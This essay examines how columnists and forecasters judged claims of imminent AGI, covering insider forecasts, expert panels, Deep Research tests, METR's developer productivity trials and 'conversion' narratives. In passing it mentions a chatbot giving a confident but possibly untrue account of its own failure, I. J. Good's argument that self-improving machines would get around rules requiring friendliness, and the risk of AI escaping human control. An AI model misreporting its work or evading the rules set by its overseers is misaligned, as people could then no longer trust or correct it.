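Amodei's forecast took longer to settle because people disagreed about what he had meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably interprets it as a forecast about his own company. Seven months after the forecast, articles reported him as saying that AI did write 90% of Anthropic's code, but the Redwood post disputes that figure. Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Amodei had also said that AI might be writing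 essentially all code by March 2026, and he was wrong about that too. But someone who had dismissed him as a salesman in March 2025, and expected AI to write a tenth of the code, would have been much further off.

The optimists did even better in mathematics. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, which met the gold-medal standard. In November 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He also wrote that Anthropic then cut the computer-checked version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

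In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates insiders' predictions about AI's capabilities from their predictions about its effects, a distinction that fits this record well. Insiders were right that AI would get much better very fast. They also said it would transform the world, but in November 2026 Hanania was still asking where the growth and the job losses were. Knowing what a model can do in a laboratory gives an engineer no special insight into how quickly a hospital or an insurance company will change how it works.

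Even on capability, insiders' record is weaker outside of tests. Many forecasters rely on a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared such forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google had released about AI in their own workplaces. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario from a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Naam's data covers only a few months and two companies, since Anthropic hadn't published anything as detailed. Still, some of the best evidence against a former insider's forecast came from the laboratories' own figures, which is awkward for anyone relying on insider testimony.

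Tallies of hits and misses should carry less weight than they seem to. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that one of five settled forecasts had come true, the one about an Olympiad medal. The four misses were those of Musk, Altman and Amodei, and Geoffrey Hinton's much older claim that radiologists would soon be obsolete. But the site collects the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the rashest, and seven of its twelve forecasts were still open. Five is also a very small sample, since a forecaster who was right half the time would get one or none out of five about 19% of the time. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That record is better, but the forecasters chose their own questions and graded their own answers.

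### Have outsiders done better?

If insiders are too excitable, an alternative is to ask people with less at stake. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys outside experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting many kinds of events. In its 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition was demanding, since the AI had to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Even so, 2047 is much later than Klein's two or three years.

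These panels have made the opposite mistake from the laboratory leaders. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panels' dates have also moved much earlier. An earlier survey of superforecasters put an even chance of AGI at 2081, although the question was slightly different. The machine learning researchers in the AI Impacts surveys have moved their dates earlier too. Forecasters who keep revising in the same direction were probably reacting too slowly before.

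The panels' underestimates of test scores don't show that the insiders' dates for AGI are right. If Naam is right that tests overstate what the models can do, the panels could be wrong about the tests and roughly right about AGI. Neither group has a track record of predicting AGI, because it happens at most once. It seems reasonable to trust laboratory staff more than the panels about what next year's models will be able to do, but the panels have no obvious disadvantage in predicting what employers and governments will do with those models.

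### What readers were told

Klein left most of his callers anonymous, with good reason, since people can lose their jobs for talking to the press. But without identifying anyone, he could have said how many there were, how many laboratories they worked for, and whether they owned shares in them. Readers could then have guessed how many independent sources the ten or twenty people amounted to.

The Times has an interest too, because it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, as Columbia Journalism Review mentioned in its interview with Read. The lawsuit's effect on a columnist is hard to predict, since a paper seeking damages might want AI to seem valuable but has no reason to want readers to admire OpenAI. Critics have ties as well. Read had written for New York magazine, whose owner, Vox Media, licenses its articles to OpenAI. He told the interviewer that he asked Vox to leave his article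 out, that its lawyers refused, and that he signed because he needed the money. He estimated that the article was worth between five and fifty dollars to OpenAI.

Newton has given readers the fullest disclosure. In Platformer's *Ethics policy* he writes that his boyfriend became a software engineer at Anthropic in January 2025, a month after Newton's essay on scepticism, and that they got engaged in February 2026. They live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep their finances separate. His partner found the job without Newton's help and won't act as a source. Newton links to this statement in every edition and puts the link at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry. He also says he owns no individual stocks apart from some options in Vox Media, his former employer.

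Newton discloses that his partner works at Anthropic. That is about as much as a reader could ask for, but readers still can't tell from it how far to discount what he writes, and probably nothing could tell them. Newton was making much the same argument before his partner joined the company, which suggests that the job didn't create his view, though it might make the view harder to give up.

Roose's main declared interest is his book. When he spoke to Sun, who was helping him with it, he was working on an inside history of the race to build AGI, a subject that would matter less to readers if AGI turned out to be decades away. The book also depended on continued access to the laboratories. He told her that he also regularly texts some people in the technology industry who go on podcasts to say how much they hate journalists, a kind of tie that ethics policies rarely mention.

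## How much can a columnist learn from using a chatbot?

A columnist can try the software instead of relying on insiders. Klein did both, and he thought that Deep Research's report on Madison's constitution and today's parties, written in minutes, matched what his teams could do in days. Anyone who paid for the product could test this, unlike the forecasts of the insiders who called him.

### What one good report shows

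A single success can refute the claim that a system can't do something. If Klein judged the report correctly, people who thought no AI could write a competent briefing on the constitution were wrong. Roose's evening with Bing's chatbot likewise showed that the product could go badly wrong. Neither session shows how often the same thing would happen.

Suppose that Deep Research writes a report this good with probability p. The chance that Klein's first attempt succeeds is then simply p. Even if p were only 5%, he would have had a one in twenty chance of getting the report he got. By the usual statistical convention, a result has to be less likely than that before it rules anything out, so one success in one trial is compatible with any success rate from 5% up. If n separate attempts all succeed, the lowest compatible rate is the one for which

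pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes in a row, with no failures | Lowest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

The true rate may not have been anywhere near 5%. But even ten perfect reports would not rule out that one in four of the tool's reports is bad, and an editor who used it would need someone to work out which ones.

The table also applies only to tasks like the ones tried. A commenter on Read's newsletter pointed out that software can summarise the arguments about Madison because Wikipedia is "sitting right there". That is a little unfair, since Klein's teams could read Wikipedia too and still needed days. But journalists can also phone people and get documents that aren't online. A columnist could receive fifty-nine good reports on constitutional history and still learn little about whether software could do either.

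Klein compared the report with his memory of his teams' work, which is an imprecise standard. Read noticed that Klein's first example was of AI replacing the people who work for him, not Klein himself, and joked that the technology makes people "think like bosses". Bosses see the finished report but not the work behind it, so they may underestimate how much of its time a team spent checking. But Klein had written a book on political polarisation and would probably have noticed a bad mistake.

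### A slightly better test

A week before Klein's episode, the journalist Timothy B. Lee published a broader version of the same experiment in *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research* (2025). He asked readers of his newsletter for difficult questions from their own fields, then sent 19 of them two reports each, one from OpenAI's product and one from Google's, without saying which was which. Sixteen preferred OpenAI's. Seven said OpenAI's report was at or near the level of an experienced professional, and most thought a person would need at least ten hours to produce something comparable.

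One of the seven was a retired architect who asked for a building-code checklist for a large educational building. The software worked for 28 minutes, got around a paywall by looking for the same standards on state and local government websites, and wrote 15,000 words. He thought the job would have taken a person six to eight hours or more.

Lee's test is better evidence than Klein's because it covered many fields and he reported the lukewarm verdicts too. If the 19 questions were a random sample of professional research tasks, seven successes would put the true success rate between about 16% and 62%. That range is wide, but much more informative than "at least 5%". It also suggests that Klein's good result wasn't a fluke, though he couldn't count on getting one every time.

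The test still included no reports by humans. The judges knew that software had written both of the reports they read, so they too were comparing those reports with their memories of colleagues' work. A few noticed that the reports left out recent events such as Donald Trump's election, which might not matter to an architect but would be a serious omission in a report on American political parties.

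Klein could have made a better comparison with fairly little effort. His teams had presumably written reports before, so he could have given Deep Research the same questions, removed the names from both sets of reports, and asked a colleague to rank them and check the facts. With twenty questions chosen in advance, he could have told readers roughly how often the software matched his staff.

### How many writers tried?

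Readers of a startling column also need to know how many other writers had dull sessions that week. Suppose twenty columnists each try a new chatbot, and each has a 10% chance of an experience worth writing about. The chance that none of them has such an experience is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one does is about 88%. Even if that columnist reports it honestly, readers will think such sessions are more common than they are.

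Most writers also try a chatbot more than once. If each of the twenty has five sessions, a 1% chance of a surprising result per session gives a 63% chance that at least one of them has a story. This is less of a problem for Klein's report than for Roose's conversation, because Klein was describing ordinary use of a product, and Lee's readers got similar results. The problem is greatest when the surprise is rare and nobody has counted the attempts.

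### Fluent text and finished reports

Even a writer who tried a chatbot a hundred times could misjudge its answers. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described a program called ELIZA that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what a person typed and answered with stock phrases or a rephrasing of the person's own words. A remark about a mother might bring a request to hear more about the family, although the program had no information about mothers. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so that she could talk to it alone.

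People now call this tendency to read understanding into fluent text the ELIZA effect. Because even a very simple program can make people feel that they are talking to a mind, the feeling by itself is poor evidence about what a program is. The effect doesn't show that today's language models understand nothing, since they can do much that ELIZA couldn't.

Klein was judging Deep Research's work, not confiding in it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks products like this invite a related mistake. In a passage quoted by Read, he compares them with early chatbots, whose conversation impressed people so much that they overlooked the limitations. Now, he says, the report format impresses people, and they underestimate "the difficulty of fact-checking 10-page papers".

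To illustrate the size of that difficulty, suppose a ten-page report makes 100 factual claims, of which 97 are right. Someone who checks ten of them at random has about a 73% chance of finding no errors. Checking all 100 at five minutes each takes more than eight hours. A tool that replaces three days' work with ten minutes of writing and a day of checking is still very useful, but comparing its "minutes" with the team's "days" leaves out the time spent checking.

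People who know a subject well are better able to judge a chatbot's answers about it. In *The Deep Research problem*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans looks at the sample report on OpenAI's product page because it is about smartphones, a subject he knows well. Read cites Evans and Willison as bloggers who are not reflexive critics of AI but found that Deep Research, despite its authoritative tone, still had the old flaws of language models. Read also grants that citations have made checking easier. But citations help only if the cited page supports the claim, and in *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2026) built an audit that measures, among other things, how often such systems make unsupported statements.

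Other users want the software because they don't know the subject. When John Q (2025) wrote *Is Deep Research deep?*, he was drafting a book against the idea that falling birth rates are a problem, which meant reading a lot of unfamiliar literature. He asked Deep Research whether theorists of population change had expected numbers to level off eventually, and got a fairly long answer that mostly amounted to yes. He also asked for DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to papers, to guard against invented references. This is a sensible precaution, but a DOI can show only that a paper exists, so someone still has to read the paper to check what it says.

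A first session may also stop before the trouble starts. Crooked Timber's *Adventures with Deep Research* (2025) describes a project on how much labour digital technology saves in the home, once the time people spend on things like retrieving passwords is taken into account. It went well until the author was nearly ready to publish and noticed that the references were incomplete. Each new draft then lost more material and was worse written than the last. A columnist who had stopped a day earlier would have had a success story. (When the author demanded an explanation, the software produced a confident one about the limits of its memory. It may be right, but it is more fluent text from the system that had just failed.)

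### METR's trial of experienced programmers

The best evidence on how well people judge their own use of AI comes from programming. METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in the first half of 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who worked regularly on large, well-known open-source projects and had an average of five years' experience on them. METR paid them $150 an hour.

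Each developer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then tossed a simulated coin for each job to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and two of Anthropic's Claude models. They completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. Because the developers defined each job before the coin toss, they couldn't appear more productive just by writing longer code or splitting one job into several, as developers could in many earlier studies.

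The researchers measured the average change in the time a job took. For a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results come to this:

| Who or what | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

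The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had added 19%. They got the direction of the effect wrong even though they were experts working in their own field, had far more practice than a columnist gets in an afternoon, and predicted fairly well which jobs would take longest.

Screen recordings suggest how this could happen. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some also told the researchers that working with AI took less effort, which could have made the work seem faster than it was.

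The slowdown doesn't apply to everyone. With only 16 developers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% slower to 39% slower. One of them, Domenic Denicola, was working on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript, which is very different work from preparing a briefing on Madison. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might speed people up a lot on small new projects or in code they don't know. An error of this size also couldn't explain Klein's result, because the difference he described was between days and minutes. The trial does cast doubt on smaller claims, such as a writer's impression that a chatbot shortens the working week by a fifth.

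### What the follow-up changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, METR (2026) reported, the original developers took 18% less time when they could use AI and the new recruits took 4% less, but the intervals for both estimates included zero (38% less to 9% more for the original developers, and 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits).

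METR regards even these numbers as unreliable because the experiment was losing the developers it most needed. More developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some off too. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they kept some jobs out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding jobs that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

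That can distort the result badly. For example, a developer might have eight jobs that take two hours each with or without AI, and two like the ones he avoided. The ten jobs take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it. If he submits only the eight ordinary jobs, the trial will show that AI saves him no time. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit, and that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

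So the 19% slowdown is not a reliable description of today's tools. But the follow-up gives little reason to trust people's impressions of their own speed, and METR repeats its warning that self-reported gains can be quite unreliable. The developers who turned down paid work clearly valued AI, but those in the first trial had also liked it, even though it slowed them down on average.

Both trials are easy to misread. METR expected this and published an essay on how to communicate surprising findings without distorting them (METR, 2025). A year later *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI and programming, said the follow-up left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged". The estimate had gone from 19% slower to 18% faster, so the reviewers seem to have overlooked a minus sign.

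### When users notice first

A defender of the columnists could say that the alternatives to personal experience aren't very good either. Public tests of AI usually set self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. Becker and colleagues found early evidence that an AI agent working alone could often write the core of a fix for the projects in their trial, but that it left out documentation and important tests and broke the projects' style rules. A test that checked only whether the code ran might pass work that no maintainer would accept. METR's experiment avoided that problem but couldn't keep up with changes in the tools.

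Meanwhile, some daily AI users had noticed a change. Six days before METR's follow-up, the Times published *The A.I. Disruption We've Been Waiting for Has Arrived* (Ford, 2026), a guest essay by Paul Ford, a writer and technologist who used to run a software services firm. Ford describes building software on the subway by typing instructions into his phone. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had long been useful but clumsy. He writes that it "suddenly got much better" in November 2025. It could now work for an hour and produce flawed but credible websites and apps in full, and he was finishing side projects that had sat in folders for a decade.

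Others reported much the same. A week later Willison (2026) posted a comment by Andrej Karpathy, who said, with some caveats, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Karpathy had complained about the industry's overpredictions only months earlier, so he didn't treat every release as a breakthrough.

Ford's evidence is better than a columnist's first encounter with a chatbot because he was comparing a tool with how it had performed before. If he is too generous to AI, he was presumably too generous in October as well, and a constant bias can't explain a sudden change. He also had old projects that he hadn't been able to finish with earlier tools. After their experiment ran into trouble, METR's researchers relied on the same sort of testimony, basing their belief that developers had become faster largely on what developers told them. Still, nobody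 has counted how often regular users report a leap that turns out not to be real.

Ford's cost estimates are weaker than his sense of timing. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that he would have paid $25,000 to have his personal website redone, and would once have charged $350,000 for a job he did on a friend's data set. The $350,000 would have covered a product manager, a designer, two engineers and four to six months of work, including testing. Ford admits that his software might fail a company's quality test, so he hasn't produced the same thing for the price of a $200-a-month subscription. The friend probably wouldn't have paid $350,000 either.

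A user can be right about his own work and miss the problems it causes for other people. *Vibe Coding* reports figures from the software company Faros, which was tracking 22,000 developers by May 2026. Individual developers were still getting more done, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer had grown several times faster than those gains. Ford saw some of this himself, and mentions open-source projects flooded with AI submissions.

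His essay is about software, a field he had worked in for decades, and he doesn't claim that AGI is near. He also tells readers in insurance, finance and architecture that the same thing will happen in their fields, but he calls this a hunch.

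## Why are so many of these accounts told as a sceptic's conversion?

Ford compared a tool with the same tool a few months earlier, but many of the other writers describe a change in themselves. They used to doubt that AGI was near, then something happened, and now they believe it. This kind of story is much older than AI. *Conversion messages and attitude change* (Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the Puritans, who made anyone wanting to join a church tell the congregation how they had been transformed.

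Columns about AI usually start with a writer who is doubtful or hasn't thought much about the subject. An encounter with a chatbot or a person upsets that view, and the writer feels afraid or sleeps badly. The writer accepts the new belief, even though some friends or readers will think less of them for it, and then urges everyone else to pay attention. Few columns include all of these steps.

Roose's Bing column has the encounter, the bad night and the warning, but he later gave Sun a calmer account of the same evening. He told her he was "goofing off" after dinner and never thought during the conversation that the Times should publish it. Around midnight he sent the transcript to his editors because he thought they would "get a kick out of this". By morning he had a dozen messages from alarmed colleagues, and he wrote the column in 45 minutes. He could have been amused at first and unsettled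 later. He also had a reason to play the evening down, since critics had accused him of seeking a sensational story. But his colleagues' alarm may also have influenced the column, and readers had no way of knowing about it.

### Brooks and Hofstadter

In July 2023 Brooks described someone else's conversion in *‘Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed’*. He had recently become what he called an "A.I. limitationist", and he was pleased to find a 2018 essay in which Douglas Hofstadter argued that Google Translate processed text without understanding it. Then he saw in a newsletter that Hofstadter had changed his mind. When Brooks phoned him, Hofstadter said ChatGPT was "scaring the daylights out of me" and that he felt jittery almost every moment of the day.

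Brooks explains why this shook him. When technology executives tell him that human-level AI is coming, he silently thinks that they may know technology but don't know the human mind. He couldn't say that about Hofstadter, who also had an argument:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find the essence of a complex situation, which people mostly do by analogy. (If a columnist says he never wanted you to read his column anyway, you think of sour grapes.)
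2. Two years earlier AI couldn't do this reliably, and now it does it all the time.
3. If a machine does this in ways that make sense, nobody has good grounds for saying that it isn't thinking.
4. Consciousness comes in degrees, and anything that thinks has some.

Conclusion: these machines are developing consciousness.

Anyone can test the second premise by giving a chatbot new situations to interpret. The fourth is a philosophical view that Hofstadter had long held, and a reader could accept the other three without it. Brooks objected that chatbots piggyback on human thought, because they learn from what people have written about their lives but have not lived themselves. He wrote that Hofstadter had not "fully converted" him.

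Hofstadter's change of mind started well before 2018, although Brooks places it in the five years after that. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a 2019 book in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a meeting at Google in May 2014. Hofstadter told about twenty engineers there that he was "terrified". He admitted that he had been "dead wrong" to predict that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. A program called EMI had also written imitation Chopin that fooled many of the teachers at a leading music school.

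Hofstadter was already afraid of AI four years before he wrote the essay that reassured Brooks. In 2014 he was very sceptical of predictions that machines would soon overtake people, though he wondered if they were wrong only about the timescale. By 2023 he thought it would happen soon, so his view had changed mainly on timing.

The chess prediction also shows why an expert's shock is hard to interpret. When a machine does something an expert thought required general intelligence, the machine may be more intelligent than the expert believed, or the task may require less intelligence. Chess clearly required less, since Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, had specialised chess hardware and no general intelligence. ChatGPT is harder to dismiss this way because it can do so many different things, but readers can't tell from Hofstadter's distress which explanation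 is right.

Other writers have built books around a scientist's change of mind. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* centres on that of the mathematician I. J. Good, which the New Statesman (2023) retells. Good came to think that self-improving machines would weaken or get around any rules requiring them to be friendly to people. His reason doesn't depend on an encounter with a machine, so readers can judge it without considering what he used to think.

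### What had they written before?

Roose's earlier work makes a conversion in 2025 unlikely. His August 2022 column, *We need to talk about how good AI is getting*, referred to "impossible acts of magic suddenly becoming possible". OpenAI had invited him to test DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and he "quickly got obsessed", spending hours asking for things like a suburban house shaped like a croissant. According to NAB Amplify's summary of the column, fewer experts were confidently predicting that the world had years or decades to prepare, and Roose wanted everyone to start "adjusting our mental models".

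Roose's column appeared three months before ChatGPT, and it already had an encounter with a product, a report of changing expert opinion and a call to others. Karpf published a sceptical reply the same day, *Let's tap the brakes on this A.I. hype-train*. He agreed that the breakthroughs were real but thought technology journalists had become convinced that the future was about to arrive. In 2025 Roose added a date and wrote with more confidence.

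Roose was wary when Sun suggested that a single interest ran through his books on evangelicals, bankers and AI researchers. He replied that such a storyline was "not particularly genuine", because he hadn't experienced his career that way. The same caution applies to anyone's account of how they came to believe in AGI.

Klein looks more like a convert. Marcus recalls that in early 2023 Klein called much of what language models wrote "surprisingly hollow, or maybe a little bit worse than that", and compared it to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, talk that has no real relationship to the truth. "I miss the old Ezra," Marcus writes. But Klein also published "This Changes Everything" that March. The two are consistent, because software that produces endless hollow text could change society a good deal, and not for the better. By 2025 Klein had a much higher opinion of what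 the software could write, and he had a date for AGI, but he had believed all along that AI would matter enormously.

Brooks changed direction more often than either of them. Current's *Reflections on A.I. in the Wake of David Brooks’s Comments Last Week* (2023) quotes a PBS interview from about two months before the Hofstadter column, in which Brooks said he had first thought AI might be as big as the mobile phone but now thought it was the Industrial Revolution. By July he was a limitationist who didn't expect massive social disruption, so his doubts were only a few months old when Hofstadter shook them. A year later Brooks was an optimist because he didn't think AI would ever be able to replace people.

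| Person | Earlier view | Later view | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | 2014: terrified, but doubtful that machines would soon overtake people | 2023: they soon will | Mostly the date |
| Roose | 2022: AI is improving fast and people should adjust | 2025: a company will probably claim AGI in 2026 or 2027 | The date and his confidence |
| Klein | Early 2023: chatbot output is hollow, but AI will transform society | 2025: AGI is two or three years away | The date, and his belief about the quality of the output |
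| Brooks | May 2023: AI is like the Industrial Revolution | July 2023: AI has firm limits, probably | His belief, and then his confidence in it |

The starting point matters because readers infer how strong the evidence was from how far the writer's view moved. As with Klein's callers, the strength of the evidence is the factor by which it multiplies the odds.

Suppose a columnist ends up thinking there is an even chance of AGI within three years. If he started at 5%, his odds were 1 to 19, so whatever changed his mind multiplied them by 19. If he started at 40%, his odds were 2 to 3, so it multiplied them by only 1.5. A writer who remembers being more sceptical than he was can therefore, without lying, make modest evidence seem much stronger than it was.

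### Do converts persuade people?

There are two common explanations for why a convert might be persuasive. Admitting a mistake in public is embarrassing and can mean losing friends or income, so a person who does it seems honest. A convert also knows the arguments on both sides and may seem to have weighed them.

Lyons and colleagues tested these explanations with 727 American adults in 2017. Each participant watched one of three videos cut from a speech by Mark Lynas, an environmentalist who helped lead the campaign against genetically modified crops before he began to defend them.

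- In the plain version, which lasted 90 seconds, Lynas listed benefits of GM crops, such as needing less insecticide.
- In the short conversion, which lasted 83 seconds, he also described his old beliefs and called them myths.
- In the long conversion, which lasted over three minutes, he added how he had changed his mind. He had noticed that he was defending climate science while campaigning against the science on GM crops, and this led him to read more of the research.

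Participants then answered five questions, including whether they would be comfortable eating GM crops and whether they would support a ban. They also rated Lynas's credibility and the strength of his arguments.

People who saw either conversion video rated the arguments about 0.28 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than people who saw the plain one. They didn't find Lynas noticeably more credible. Each extra point of argument strength went with a rise of 0.53 on the combined scale of attitudes to GM crops, so the estimated effect through the arguments was

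0.28 × 0.53 ≈ 0.15

with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.25. This is a small effect, about a fifth of the scale's standard deviation. It came from how people judged the arguments, and the idea that converts persuade because they seem braver or more honest found no support.

It isn't clear that the conversion itself made the message more persuasive. The experiment had no video in which a lifelong supporter of GM crops raised and answered the same objections. Lyons told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the "two-sided nature" of the message, presenting old beliefs and refuting them, made it more effective than a straightforward argument. A lifelong supporter could present and refute other people's beliefs in much the same way.

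The study has other weaknesses. The researchers asked about attitudes before they asked about the arguments, so people who already felt better about GM crops may have rated the arguments more kindly. And 54% of those who saw the plain video said that Lynas had changed his mind, compared with just over 90% of those who saw him say so. Some plain-video viewers may have guessed this from the title card, which named his books on climate change. If so, the plain video was partly a conversion story too, and the experiment may have understated the difference between the two videos.

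The long version of Lynas's conversion story, which included his account of how he had changed his mind, was not measurably more effective than the short one, even though that account is what a careful reader would most want to hear.

Research on vaccines suggests a different explanation. University of Kansas' *Study finds conversion messages effective in reaching vaccine-hesitant populations* (2022) describes an experiment in which stories about people who had overcome their reluctance persuaded hesitant readers better than one-sided appeals. In a follow-up, *Re-Routing Persuasion* (2024), Conlin, Kumble and colleagues found that such messages worked by making readers feel similar to the speaker. Unlike Lyons and colleagues, they did not find that the messages worked through argument strength. In the university's *Study shows narrative conversion messages boost attitudes about COVID vaccinations*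 (2024), Conlin advises that a convert's former beliefs should overlap with the audience's current ones.

That would suit a Times columnist, whose old doubts about AI are probably much like his readers'. But none of these experiments tested a column about AI. Only 8% of Lyons's participants said they knew a lot about genetic modification, and people who use a chatbot every day may be harder to persuade.

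For a journalist in 2025, the attention and like-minded company that came with publicly changing one's mind about AI may also well have outweighed the insults. Sun joked that Roose tries to "AGI-pill" people, meaning convert them to belief in AGI, and gets yelled at on social media all day. Roose, who as a student had gone undercover among evangelicals and spent a week trying, mostly without success, to convert drunk holidaymakers in Florida, answered that he was "invincible now". He also said that he had been "dining out on" the Bing column for years, and that there is something affirming about staking part of your identity on a fringe belief that then becomes mainstream.

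### When is a change of mind evidence?

A change of mind is useful to readers if the writer gives a new reason that they can check. Hofstadter, for example, said he had never expected deep thinking to come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. Someone on LessWrong replied that a language model does have a kind of loop, since each word it writes goes back into its input. It is still debatable whether that loop is enough for thinking, but Hofstadter's reason was specific enough for strangers to examine, unlike his nervousness.

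The New Atlantis' *Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal* gives both kinds of reason. It suggests abandoning "deep skepticism" partly because a great many people feel that something is different this time. It also lists other reasons. The first, which a reader can test in an afternoon, is that one system can now do a wide range of things, whereas earlier kinds of AI were specialised.

When a writer changes his mind because the people around him have changed theirs, readers may count the same evidence twice, as they could with Klein's callers. Brooks listed an authority figure changing his or her mind among the things that kept surprising him. His own wavering came largely from Hofstadter's, so it added little to what Hofstadter had already said. In an essay on "feeling the AGI", the reporter for MIT Technology Review complains that researchers who take AGI for granted talk as if they know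 something he doesn't, yet nobody has ever been able to tell him what it is. His comparison of AGI to a conspiracy theory is unfair to researchers who can point to published results, but it fits better when people offer only the feeling.

Some people also became more sceptical, and Wallace-Wells collected several examples in August 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that successive improvements in language models were taking rapidly growing amounts of resources. Tyler Cowen and Dwarkesh Patel, both enthusiasts, had begun to stress how hard it is to fit AI into human organisations. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had suggested that economic growth was a better measure of progress than AGI. Newport, already a sceptic, argued in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that the methods companies were using to refine trained models would bring better products but no more large leaps.

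Ord and Newport gave reasons that later events could test, and the mathematical results of 2026 count against Newport's. Brooks's return to optimism is harder to check, because he based it on his view that people who fear AI underestimate the human mind. If Klein's change of mind is evidence that AGI is near, these writers' views are some evidence that it isn't. Such views are easier to miss, though, because people who think AGI is further off are rarely alarmed enough to write a column about it.

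### Wright and Brockes

Writers were still telling conversion stories in 2026. In *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) interviewed Wright, a veteran journalist with a book on AI coming out that month. Wright had met Geoffrey Hinton in 1983 but completely missed the importance of neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots. Forty years later he gave GPT-4 an elaborate story about a student and a professor and asked what the student would feel at the end. It answered "schadenfreude". Wright thought "oh sh-t" and decided that the model really understood human nature.

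One good answer is weak evidence for such a large conclusion, but Wright also says exactly what he had got wrong. In 1983 he assumed that people would have to build the connection between words and their meanings into a machine by hand. He now thinks a network can work out how to represent meaning by learning to predict text. Researchers can investigate this claim about how the technology works whether or not Wright was ever surprised.

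Wright tells a second story, about a confusing medical report after his cancer treatment. The chatbots he consulted said that something might need investigating. When he pointed to an odd sentence, Claude suggested that the radiologist had left out the word "no". Wright presents this as a case of AI catching a doctor's mistake, but he had to find the sentence himself.

Emma Brockes of The Guardian had been inattentive rather than sceptical. In *It's finally happened*, she admits that she had never given AI "more than two seconds' thought" beyond its effect on her income and her children's job prospects. She was boycotting ChatGPT, but she didn't use it anyway. A New Yorker investigation of OpenAI's Sam Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, changed her mind.

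She tried the chatbot only then, asking it to summarise the article and telling it that she was afraid of ending up in a "permanent underclass". It replied that people's lives are more fluid than the phrase suggests. Brockes found this "wholly witless", and thought the danger lay in how harmless the chatbot seemed. She worried in 2026 even though her chatbot was bland, whereas Roose had worried in 2023 because his was strange and menacing. The conversation was unlikely to reassure her whatever the chatbot said, so readers can learn little about AI from it. Her case for concern depends on Farrow and Marantz's reporting about Altman and the risk of AI escaping human control, which readers can judge for themselves.

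## What did critics say the columns got wrong or left out?

Marcus responded to Klein the day after the Buchanan episode came out, and Read responded within the week. They disagreed with Klein for different reasons, and with each other on some points. Marcus thinks AGI is a sensible idea but a premature one, while Read wants journalists to stop using the term. Karpf, in *On the Miraculous Tradition in Silicon Valley Thought*, suspects that people believe in AGI because they badly need something to rescue them.

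### Was there any technical evidence?

Marcus put the chance of AGI arriving within two or three years at "almost zero". He complained that Klein had mentioned one good experience with Deep Research and otherwise relied on what people in industry and government told him. As a cognitive scientist, Marcus starts from what general intelligence requires. He thinks an AGI should be able, reliably, to:

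- apply an abstract rule to new cases, however little they resemble the ones it trained on
- reason with abstractions
- keep track of individual people and things without making up facts about them
- understand complicated grammar and meaning

He had published the same list in a 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, and says nobody has since found a principled solution to any of these problems.

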